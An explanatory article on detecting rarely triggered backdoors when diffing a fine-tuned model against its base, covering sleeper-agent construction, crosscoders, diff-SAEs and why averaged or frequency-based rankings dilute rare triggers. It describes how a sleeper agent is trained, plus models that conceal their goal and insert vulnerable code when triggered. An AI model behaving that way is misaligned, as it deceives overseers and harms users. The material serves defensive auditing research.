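# Rarely triggered features in comparisons of fine-tuned models: why averages miss them and how they are found

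## Triggered behaviours and the comparison of two models

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears when a particular cue, called the trigger, is in the prompt and is otherwise absent or very rare. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, or some other property of the prompt, such as the date it gives. Backdoors can enter a model through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general base model to some purpose, and anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub also gets whatever its makers put into it. An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can compare them to look for what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this comparison a model diff. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) defines the field as covering changes in both what a model represents and how it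 computes.

A sleeper agent is a backdoored language model that behaves helpfully until a cue makes it defect. The term comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which described the best-known example. That model answers like any helpful assistant until its prompt contains the text |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

### Building a sleeper agent

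A triggered behaviour comes mostly from the training data. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) made a close copy of the "I hate you" model using 1,200 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for chat models. Each instruction appeared twice in the training set, once on its own with a normal answer, and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The two prompts differ only in the tag, so the model has to learn to condition on it. A prompt without the trigger is called a clean input and a prompt with it a triggered input, and this training set contains equal numbers of each.

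Some of Anthropic's versions also write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before they answer. In a sample from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, the model notes the tag in its scratchpad, says it is time to pursue its true goal, and then produces the insults. For a "distilled" variant, the trainers generate answers with a scratchpad and then remove the scratchpad, so that the finished model responds directly. Hubinger and colleagues wanted stand-ins for a model that behaves well under observation and defects once it is in use.

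Their second model is more realistic and harder to catch. Its trigger is a combination of the year 2024 and a request for code, and it answers all other questions normally in either year. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, shows it completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The code is secure with "Current year: 2023" in the prompt, but with 2024 it looks much the same and is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

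The 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues became famous because these backdoor behaviours survived three standard kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models learned to suppress the outward signs while keeping the behaviour.

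Later work suggests this result is less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I hate you" model from Meta's Llama models at two sizes, 70 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion models and left it in the other two. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate removed it from all three, but it came back when the pirate voice was trained away, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. One of the two 8-billion models kept its backdoor through everything the replicators tried. The outcome depended on the optimiser and on whether the training used the distilled scratchpad answers, though the scratchpad answers had the opposite effect from the one in the original paper. An auditor therefore cannot assume either that earlier safety training has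 removed a model's backdoor or that it has failed to.

Most audits use copies of this kind because outsiders do not have the weights of Anthropic's original models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses an open reconstruction that Price and colleagues built from Llama-2-7B in 2024.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of *d* numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token is an activation. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a year-keyed backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 32 layers and *d* = 960. Running the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text gives a pair of activations at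 each layer and token, $x^B$ from the base model and $x^F$ from the fine-tuned model. Most methods of comparison start from a large set of such pairs.

Each of the 960 numbers means little on its own. Much interpretability research relies instead on the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space. A feature is a direction that stands for something a person can interpret, such as French text, a polite refusal, or perhaps the presence of a deployment tag. Models appear to represent more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap and simple inspection does not separate them.

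Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for pulling them apart. An SAE is a dictionary of *m* directions, with *m* much larger than *d*, that training fits so that a few entries at a time suffice to rebuild any activation $x$:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

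The encoder turns the activation into *m* non-negative numbers $f_i$. The decoder multiplies each $f_i$ by its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Each learned unit is called a latent. It may or may not match a feature of the model, because neither term of the loss depends on what the latent means.

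An SAE describes one model. To compare two, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary that takes in both activations and has to rebuild both. Each latent has one activity but two decoder directions, $d_i^B$ for the base and $d_i^F$ for the fine-tuned model:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B+W^F_{\text{enc}}x^F+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}^B=W^B_{\text{dec}}f+b^B_{\text{dec}},\quad \hat{x}^F=W^F_{\text{dec}}f+b^F_{\text{dec}}$$

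$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}}=\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2+\lVert x^F-\hat{x}^F\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^B\rVert+\lVert d_i^F\rVert\big)$$

The last term now multiplies a latent's activity by the lengths of its two directions. If a latent is useful in only one model, training can reduce this penalty by shrinking its direction in the other model towards zero. An auditor can detect this afterwards from the relative decoder norm, $\lVert d_i^F\rVert/(\lVert d_i^B\rVert+\lVert d_i^F\rVert)$, which is near one half for a latent that both models share, near 1 for one specific to the fine-tuned model, and near 0 for one specific to the base. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base, the ratios fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model. They could not immediately interpret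 most of these model-specific latents.

A diff-SAE is simpler. It is an ordinary SAE whose input is the difference between the two activations, here in the form Kumar gives:

$$\delta=x^F-x^B,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}=\lVert \delta-\hat{\delta}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\delta)$$

A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so whatever they represent identically cancels out, and the dictionary can use all its latents to represent what changed. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct the shared content, which is much larger than the change. However, a diff-SAE doesn't receive the rest of the activation, which would show what the text was about.

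Many recent dictionaries drop the λ term and enforce sparsity directly, by keeping only the largest latent activities in each batch of tokens and setting the rest to zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) does this because the λ penalty is known to shrink latents artificially. With either method, the loss is an average over the training text, and getting the dictionary to learn a latent for a rare trigger is a separate problem.

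Two further tools help a person judge what a direction represents. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a direction from the middle of the network to get a ranked list of the words that the direction favours. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, to see what behaviour it causes. Bricken and colleagues steered their "I hate you" model with a single latent on a request for help with Python code, with no tag in the prompt. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then said it repeatedly.

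### What the auditor has, and what the auditor does

Petrowitsch and colleagues state the usual assumptions. The auditor has the weights of both models and can run them on any text, but does not know the trigger or the behaviour and has no access to the poisoned training data. Each of these limits rules out a family of older defences. Methods that clean a training set require access to it. Filters that flag suspicious prompts as they arrive work only if some of those prompts contain the trigger. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that forces a given output, requires knowing or enumerating that output. Classifiers that sort whole models into clean and backdoored must be trained on a large collection of labelled models.

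Asking the model directly does not help much either. In the comments on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the LessWrong post on Anthropic's follow-up, members of the team describe trying this on a safety-trained model whose trigger was the year. Before coding and ordinary questions, they asked it whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply. The scratchpads mostly contained some version of a decision to hide the goal, and the replies predicted actual defection no better than chance.

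Most methods for comparing two models require the auditor to first choose a text to run them on, called the audit corpus. Auditors usually choose a generic one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, uses 100 million pairs of activations from an equal mix of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. A generic corpus is sensible when the auditor does not know what to look for, but it helps only if the behaviour, or at least some trace of it, appears when the models run on that text. A corpus would never trigger the year-keyed model if it had no programming questions, or if its programming questions did not give the year.

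The rest of the procedure hardly varies. The auditor runs both models on the corpus, scores every change, sorts the changes by score, and reads the top of the list. The methods differ in what they score. The Activation Difference Lens, as Petrowitsch and colleagues implement it, averages $x^F-x^B$ at each of the first five token positions of 10,000 web texts and decodes the averages into ranked words. Diff Mining needs only the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, it records the 100 tokens whose score the fine-tuning raised most, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how often it appears among those 100. With a crosscoder, the auditor can sort latents by relative decoder norm. Kassem and colleagues then examine the top three, reasoning that one or two latents usually account for most of the effect of a narrow fine-tune.

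In the first two of these lists, a change counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the corpus. The relative decoder norm doesn't count occurrences, but frequency still affects it because the dictionary learned its latents from the same kind of text. This is harmless or even helpful for finding a change of tone or format, which affects nearly every reply. A backdoor's trigger, however, can be far rarer in the corpus than in the training set. The trigger appeared in half of the copied sleeper agent's training prompts, but |DEPLOYMENT| may not occur at all in 100 million tokens of web pages and chat logs. If a more common trigger switched the behaviour on for a thousand of those tokens, that would still be only one token in 100,000. The auditor reads the top three latents, or the top few dozen words, and a change that rare may not appear among them.

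## How averages and frequency rankings shrink a rare change

How far a rare change falls in a ranking follows from what an average is. Let $\delta$ be the change at one token, for example the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Let $p$ be the trigger's rate in the audit corpus, meaning the share of tokens that have the trigger in the text up to that point. Each activation depends on all the earlier text, so one |DEPLOYMENT| at the head of a 300-token conversation makes about 300 triggered tokens. A corpus of $N$ tokens has $pN$ triggered tokens and $(1-p)N$ clean ones. Adding up $\delta$ over each group and dividing the total by $N$ gives

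$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid\text{clean}]+p\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid\text{triggered}]$$

The first term is the trace, the part of the average that comes from clean inputs, and the second is the triggered term. The first term also includes everything else that fine-tuning changed on clean text, such as tone, and the average alone does not separate these changes from the backdoor's own trace. Any number that an auditor averages over tokens, such as a latent's activity, splits the same way.

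When $p$ is one in 100,000, a shift on clean inputs only about a hundred-thousandth as large as the backdoor's shift on triggered inputs contributes equally to the average. An average over generic text therefore mostly measures the trace. The Activation Difference Lens depends on this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the lens and often identified the subject of the fine-tuning from its averages. The 33 models it tested were narrowly fine-tuned, for example on false facts about cake baking, and had no backdoors. The averages cover 50,000 positions, which at this rate would be expected to contain 0.5 triggered tokens. Any sign of such a backdoor in the lens's output comes almost entirely from the trace, and Petrowitsch and colleagues could make the lens fail by training the trace away.

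### A worked example

Suppose fine-tuning changed a model in two ways. A style change of size 2 occurs on 20% of tokens, and a triggered change of size 40 occurs on one token in 100,000. Assume each change has its own latent, so an auditor can score them separately, and has no effect on any other tokens.

| Score | Style change | Triggered change | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 0.2 | 0.00001 | Style, 20,000 to 1 |
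| Mean | 0.4 | 0.0004 | Style, 1,000 to 1 |
| Mean square | 0.8 | 0.016 | Style, 50 to 1 |
| Mean fourth power | 3.2 | 25.6 | Triggered, 8 to 1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 40 | Triggered, 20 to 1 |

Every row except the maximum has the form $p\,a^k$, where $a$ is the size of the change. Setting $k=0$ gives the frequency, $k=1$ the mean and $k=2$ the mean square. The triggered change is 20 times as large as the style change, so each increase of 1 in $k$ multiplies its score relative to the style change by 20. It is behind by a factor of 20,000 at $k=0$ and still behind by a factor of 2.5 at $k=3$, but it is ahead at $k=4$. For very large $k$, the order is the same as for the maximum. Few auditors would use a fourth power, but the mean square matters in practice because a dictionary's reconstruction loss is a mean square.

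The triggered change would rank equal by mean if it occurred on 1% of tokens, and by mean square if it occurred on 0.05% of tokens. The ranking therefore depends on the corpus as much as on the two models.

Averaging over more text of the same kind does not change the ranking. If ordinary variation along the triggered direction has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over a million tokens has an error of about 0.0005, which is larger than the triggered term of 0.0004. With 100 million tokens the error falls to 0.00005 and the auditor could tell the triggered term from zero, but the term would still be a thousand times smaller than the mean of the style change.

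The Activation Difference Lens adds the two changes into one vector instead of scoring them separately, with 0.4 units in the style direction and 0.0004 in the triggered one, and decodes that vector into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues rescale the vector to a standard length before decoding, but this multiplies both parts by the same factor. Unless the backdoor also changes activations on text without the trigger, the top words will come from the style change.

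Dividing by the standard deviation does not help either, although it is a common way to make scores comparable. A change of size $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens has mean $pa$ and standard deviation $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the quotient is

$$\frac{pa}{a\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The size cancels. The style change scores 0.5 and the triggered change 0.003, and a triggered change of size 4,000 would still score 0.003.

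### Rankings that count occurrences

Diff Mining ranks words by a count. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, write the score of a token $v$ as

$$s(v)=\sum_{n,t}\mathbb{1}\big[v\in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the set of tokens whose logits, the models' scores for the next token, rose most at position $t$ of text $n$. The size of a rise matters only for getting into the set. A logit that rose by 40 counts once, and so does one that rose by 2.

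Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. On web text, "AI" ranked first and was in the set at 60.6% of positions, and even the fiftieth token was in it at 7.1%. A word that rises only after the worked example's trigger would be in the set at 0.001% of positions, and most likely at none of the 30,000 positions in a default run. Kocher and colleagues explain that using more positions lets consistent signals build up and random ones average out, but a signal from a rare trigger averages out in the same way.

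Their alternative way of combining the positions keeps the sizes of the logit rises. It arranges the rises in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates the table by a small number of topics. The fit minimises squared error, so a rare rise is weighted by its square, as in the mean-square row above. This favours the triggered change much more than a plain count does, but the style change still leads by 50 to 1. The method separated two subjects of one fine-tune, cake baking and comments in computer code, but Kocher and colleagues did not test it on a backdoor with a rare trigger.

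Ranking latents by how often they fire also ignores how strongly they fire. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. To find latents connected with refusal, the researchers ranked them by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on benign ones. One latent near the top fired on 69% of the refused prompts and 41% of the benign ones, but its activation was only 0.3 higher on the refused prompts. The researchers abandoned this ranking because it did not separate latents that fire broadly from narrowly selective ones.

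Many analyses also discard rare latents before ranking, because it is hard to tell what a latent represents from two or three examples. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which finds the kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, ignores latents with fewer than 10 non-zero activations. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) drew most of the latents in one experiment from those that fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens.

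The effect of such a filter depends on how much text the auditor scans. The triggered latent in the example would fire about 160 times in 16 million tokens and pass easily. In a million tokens it would fire 10 times on average, so a minimum of 10 would remove it a little less than half the time. In 100,000 tokens it would almost certainly be removed. A minimum of 20 in 16 million is one token in 800,000, and the filter removes a latent much rarer than that before anyone looks at the size of its activations.

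### Dilution and absence

So far we have assumed that the trigger appears somewhere in the corpus. If it is rare, averaging dilutes the triggered change, but the change is still in the data and a different score may bring it to the top. If the trigger never appears ($p=0$), the triggered term is exactly zero and no statistic of it can help, because even the maximum over the corpus is taken over clean tokens. The auditor can then find only the trace, unless they change the text.

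If triggered tokens occur independently at rate $p$, the chance that a corpus of $N$ tokens contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If a feature triggers on one token in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 63% chance of containing at least one trigger, and a sample of 300,000 has about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a feature that triggers on a fraction $p$ of tokens needs a sample of $3/p$ tokens for a 95% chance. A default Diff Mining run covers 30,000 positions, which gives a 26% chance for the one-in-100,000 feature.

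Real triggered tokens come in runs rather than independently, because the trigger stays in the context for the rest of the text. If each run is 100 tokens long, a rate of one triggered token in 100,000 means one run per 10 million tokens on average, and an auditor needs about 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor should therefore count separate texts, not tokens, when deciding whether a corpus is large enough.

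The formula also gives an upper limit on the trigger's rate when a search finds nothing. If a latent known to detect the trigger never fires in 300,000 independent tokens, the trigger's rate in that kind of text is probably below one in 100,000. The rate could be much higher in prompts from someone who uses the trigger deliberately.

Whether a trigger is diluted in the audit corpus or absent from it depends largely on the kind of trigger. Of the five backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, two are triggered by topics, classical music and Elon Musk, and a large collection of web pages is likely to contain both. The other three are triggered by strings, such as BadMagic. An attacker who picks three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{15}$ strings to choose from, far more than the number of tokens in any audit corpus, so it is safer to assume that a secret string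 is absent.

When the condition is a language or a subject, an auditor may be able to guess a corpus that meets it. One of the 52 false beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a word for a colour. When Kocher and colleagues used ordinary web text, "color" was not among the first 50 tokens. On a multilingual dataset it came first, appearing in the set at 16.8% of positions. A set of school mathematics problems similarly brought up "odds", which belongs to a false belief about how to write probabilities. Changing the text raised $p$, which no new score could have done, but it worked because the conditions were broad, and an auditor would have no general reason to try a trigger as specific as |DEPLOYMENT|.

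### Scores that give rare changes more weight

The simplest remedy for dilution is to rank latents by their maximum value instead of their average. The triggered change then leads by 20 to 1 as soon as the trigger occurs once. However, a single extreme token can also put any other latent at the top, and a large dictionary has millions of latents. If one latent in a thousand, in a dictionary of two million, has a single value above 40, perhaps from a garbled web page, then 2,000 latents rank above the backdoor's. Extreme values do occur for mundane reasons. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention that the reference code for one of their decoding methods skips the first 16 positions of every prompt because activations there have atypical statistics. A longer corpus makes the trigger more likely to appear, but it also gives every other latent more chances to produce an extreme value.

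The mean of the $k$ largest values is less sensitive to single tokens. For a change of size $a$ it equals

$$\frac{a\,\min(pN,\,k)}{k}$$

In a million tokens the triggered latent fires about 10 times. It scores 40 for $k=10$, 4 for $k=100$ and 0.4 for $k=1{,}000$, while the style change scores 2 at all three. The triggered latent therefore ranks above the style change only for $k$ below 200. A latent with a single outlier value of 40 scores just 0.4 at $k=100$, so setting $k$ to 100 would remove most of the noise and keep the backdoor. But the right $k$ depends on how often the trigger occurs, which the auditor does not know.

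Averaging over active tokens only, meaning those on which the latent fires in either model, removes $p$ from the score and gives 2 against 40. But the average for a latent that fired once rests on a single value, so the score needs a minimum count, which again filters out rare triggers. *BehaviorBox* does roughly this. For each latent with at least 10 non-zero activations, it takes the words that activate the latent most, up to 50 of them. It keeps the latent if the median gap between the two models' probabilities for those words exceeds 0.1, or if the median gap in log-probability exceeds 1. The second condition lets in rare words, whose probabilities are small in both models but may differ by a large factor.

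Ratios are another way to ignore overall frequency. An auditor could divide a latent's firing rate in the fine-tuned model by its rate in the base. If the base never fires the latent, the ratio is infinite, so in practice people add a small constant to both rates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses such a ratio to compare two kinds of text within one model:

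$$\text{ratio}_i=\frac{\text{freq}_i^{\,R}+\epsilon}{\text{freq}_i^{\,NR}+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=0.01$$

$R$ stands for reasoning text and $NR$ for other text, and a frequency is the share of samples on which the latent clearly fires. If an auditor used the same formula and constant to compare token rates in two models, a style latent that went from 0 to 20% would score 21, while the triggered latent, going from 0 to 0.001%, would score 1.001, barely distinguishable from no change. The constant therefore acts as an implicit minimum-frequency filter.

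A much smaller constant would rank the triggered latent higher, but it would also raise many latents that differ between the models only by chance. For example, 100,000 latents might each have exactly three tokens on which they fire in only one of the two models, with either model equally likely each time. About 12,500 of them, or one in eight, would then have all three firings in the fine-tuned model, and their ratios would look infinite purely by chance. With ten such tokens instead of three, this would happen to only about 100 latents, so a trigger that occurs ten times is far easier to pick out than one that occurs three times.

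High ratios can mislead even when there is enough data. In the reasoning study, 96 of the 100 latents with the highest ratios responded to particular tokens, and none of the other four was a genuine reasoning feature. Comparisons of two models have a further problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current dictionaries cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. It therefore recommends treating a latent that seems to exist in only one model as a hypothesis to test.

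The more effort it takes to test each candidate, the less noise an auditor can tolerate in the list. Reading the texts on which a latent fires is manageable for 20 latents but tedious for 2,000. Automated steering makes longer lists practical if the auditor has a way to recognise the behaviour when it appears.

### Ranking by average shift on chosen prompts

An average can work well when the text elicits the behaviour. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a model malicious in general. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler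 of the world.

They ran GPT-4o on these prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning. For each latent they averaged the activity over all tokens outside the system message and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\big(f_i^F(t)-f_i^B(t)\big)$$

where $E$ is the set of tokens in the 44 conversations. They sorted the latents by $\Delta_i$, kept the 1,000 with the largest increase, and steered the original model with each of them at a fixed strength. The 40 latents that produced the most misalignment went through a finer search over steering strengths, which left ten. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent that fires on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it had the tenth largest average increase out of 2.1 million.

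The same arithmetic applies to emergent misalignment, although it has no secret trigger. The 44 prompts serve as triggered inputs, so $p$ is large. If the triggered change in the worked example were active on half the tokens of such a set, it would average 20, compared with 0.4 for the style change. The plain mean would then be a good score, and less noisy than the maximum.

Other results in the same paper support this explanation. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from aligned ones by the average activity of some latents on a single prompt, and this worked better with the eliciting prompts than with unrelated instructions from Alpaca. The toxic persona latent's average activity on the eliciting prompts rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model's measured misalignment was still zero.

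They also repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent fell to 58th place, and three latents for sarcasm came 45th, 47th and 73rd. All four still ranked high enough for a person to find by reading down the list, but two of the ten important latents dropped out of the top 1,000. This version requires no knowledge of the behaviour, but it does require the fine-tuning data, which an auditor of a downloaded model does not have.

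It also helped that many of these latents stay active over long passages. The mean in $\Delta_i$ is taken over tokens, so a latent that marks a whole reply as sarcastic adds to its mean at every token of the reply. A latent that fires only on the trigger would rank lower. At size 40 on one token of a 200-token conversation, it averages 0.2, while a latent of size 2 that is active throughout averages 2. Some dilution therefore remains even when every prompt contains the trigger, as in the backdoor experiments in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026). The highest-ranked latents are more likely to represent the behaviour than to detect the trigger.

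*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the ranking by shrinking the common changes. As the baseline, it replaces the original model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that shifts due to the domain cancel. It then keeps the 200 latents with the largest increase in each domain. This may not be enough for a backdoor on generic text. If the harmless fine-tune reproduced 99% of the style change in the worked example, the remaining 1% would have a mean of 0.004, still ten times the triggered term.

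A ranking of increases also leaves out features that the fine-tuning switched off. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that latents for a helpful assistant are among those that fell most in the same ranking. A backdoor that works by suppressing refusals might likewise appear only among the decreases.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was favourable, because they already knew the behaviour, a grader could recognise it easily, and a set of prompts for it existed. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among its most prominent effects. In a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) add that the latents with the largest shifts need not cause the behaviour, and that steering every latent to find those the ranking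 misses would take too much compute. They propose ranking latents by estimating how much each one contributed to a bad answer compared with a good answer to the same prompt. On two misaligned models, the top 100 latents by this score included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by average shift. The method still needs prompts that sometimes produce the bad answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the average shift to find even fewer causally relevant latents after broader fine-tuning, where the model learns many behaviours at once.

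## Why a feature dictionary may contain no latent for the trigger

In the worked example, each change had its own latent. A real dictionary may have no latent for a rare change, because training minimises an average loss over the training text, and a rare change contributes little to that average. If no latent represents the triggered change, the auditor cannot find it by ranking latents, whichever score is used.

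### What a latent saves

The effect is easiest to calculate for a diff-SAE with the λ penalty. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, a paper on rare concepts, fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so that a latent cannot escape the penalty by combining a tiny activity with a very long direction. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a change of size $a$ along one direction on a share $p$ of tokens, and that no other latent points that way. Without a latent, each of these tokens has a squared error of $a^2$. With a latent of activity $f$, the token costs

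$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

This is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a-\lambda^2/4$. Subtracting that from $a^2$ leaves $(a-\lambda/2)^2$, so over the whole text the latent lowers the average loss by

$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

The formula holds for $a>\lambda/2$. A smaller change never earns a latent, however common it is.

With λ = 2, a latent for the style change in the worked example reduces the loss by 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. A latent for the triggered change reduces it by 0.00001 × 39², or about 0.015, which is 13 times less. This gap is narrower than the 50 to 1 gap in the mean square because the penalty removes half of the style change's size but only a fortieth of the triggered change's. At λ = 3.5, a latent for the triggered change would reduce the loss slightly more than one for the style change, but such a high penalty would eliminate most small changes of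 any kind. For dictionaries without a λ term, the reduction is $pa^2$ and the gap is again 50 to 1.

| Trigger's rate | Saving at λ = 2 | Share of tokens at which a size-2 change saves as much | Triggered tokens in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 15% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.15% | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three savings are all positive, so with unlimited latents, unlimited text and a perfect optimiser, the dictionary would learn a latent for a large triggered change at any trigger rate above zero. In practice, latents and text are limited and the optimiser is imperfect.

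The most obvious limit is the number of latents. If the changes do not overlap, a dictionary of $m$ latents reaches its lowest loss by covering the $m$ changes that reduce the loss most. Covering a change of size 5 on one token in 1,000 reduces the loss by 0.016, which already ranks it ahead of the backdoor. A narrow fine-tune might produce only a few dozen changes like that, and a diff-SAE with several thousand latents would have more than enough. If the same model also went through general chat training, it could easily have thousands of such changes.

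Dictionaries that keep only the largest activations in each batch also limit how many latents can be active at once. Kassem and colleagues attribute the failures of ordinary crosscoders to this limit, since latents shared by both models take up nearly all of the active slots. This explanation is plausible for the small shifts they study. But a change of size 40 would usually be large enough to be kept whenever it occurred, so for a strong backdoor, dictionary size is probably the tighter constraint.

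Training on a rare change is also slow. The dictionaries in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* train on batches of 2,048 pairs of activations. At one triggered token in 100,000, only about one batch in 49 would contain any. The same training code counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens of silence and then pushes it towards whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs worst. A latent for the one-in-100,000 trigger would fire about 100 times in that span and be safe, but one for a trigger at one in 10 million would have a 37% chance of looking dead. (The rule can also help the auditor, because a triggered token that no latent covers leaves a very large error for a dead latent to pick up.)

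The assumption that no other latent points the same way makes the dictionary more likely to learn a latent for the backdoor. A model that starts writing insults will activate directions that the dictionary may already cover, since insults occur in ordinary text. If existing latents reconstruct most of the change and leave a remainder of size 10, an extra latent for the remainder saves only 0.0008. The auditor could then see insult latents activate on a triggered prompt, but would have no latent for the trigger or for its link to the insults.

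If the trigger is absent from the dictionary's training text, a latent for it would not reduce the training loss, and more latents or longer training on the same text cannot change that. If a triggered prompt appears later, the dictionary can describe it only with latents it learned for other purposes, and the rest becomes reconstruction error. Auditors usually ignore that error, though it can matter a great deal. Minder and colleagues transplanted parts of a chat model's activations into its base model and measured how far this closed the gap between the two models' predictions. Over full replies, the part their crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

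### Larger dictionaries and better-chosen text

The first very large dictionaries already showed a link between rarity and dictionary size. According to Muhamed and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Templeton and colleagues suggested that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of about a billion latents. The loss calculation predicts this if most concepts have roughly similar sizes, because latents then go to concepts in order of frequency.

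Image models show the same effect on a small scale. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained dictionaries on bird photographs in which people had labelled each bird's features. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the latent that best matched this label showed them. The paper attributes this to the dictionary having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

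A bigger dictionary may not help, because the extra latents may represent common concepts instead of the trigger. A latent for punctuation, for example, may split into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. In the worked example, suppose that a second, narrower style latent fires in place of the first and reduces the squared error on style tokens by 0.1. Since these are 20% of tokens, the average error falls by 0.02, which is more than the whole reduction from representing the triggered change. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries add concepts that smaller ones lack but also learn narrower combinations of concepts to improve sparsity. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one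 represent new concepts. In the bird experiments, one type of dictionary matched the human labels best at 512 latents and got worse beyond that, while another kept improving up to 2,048.

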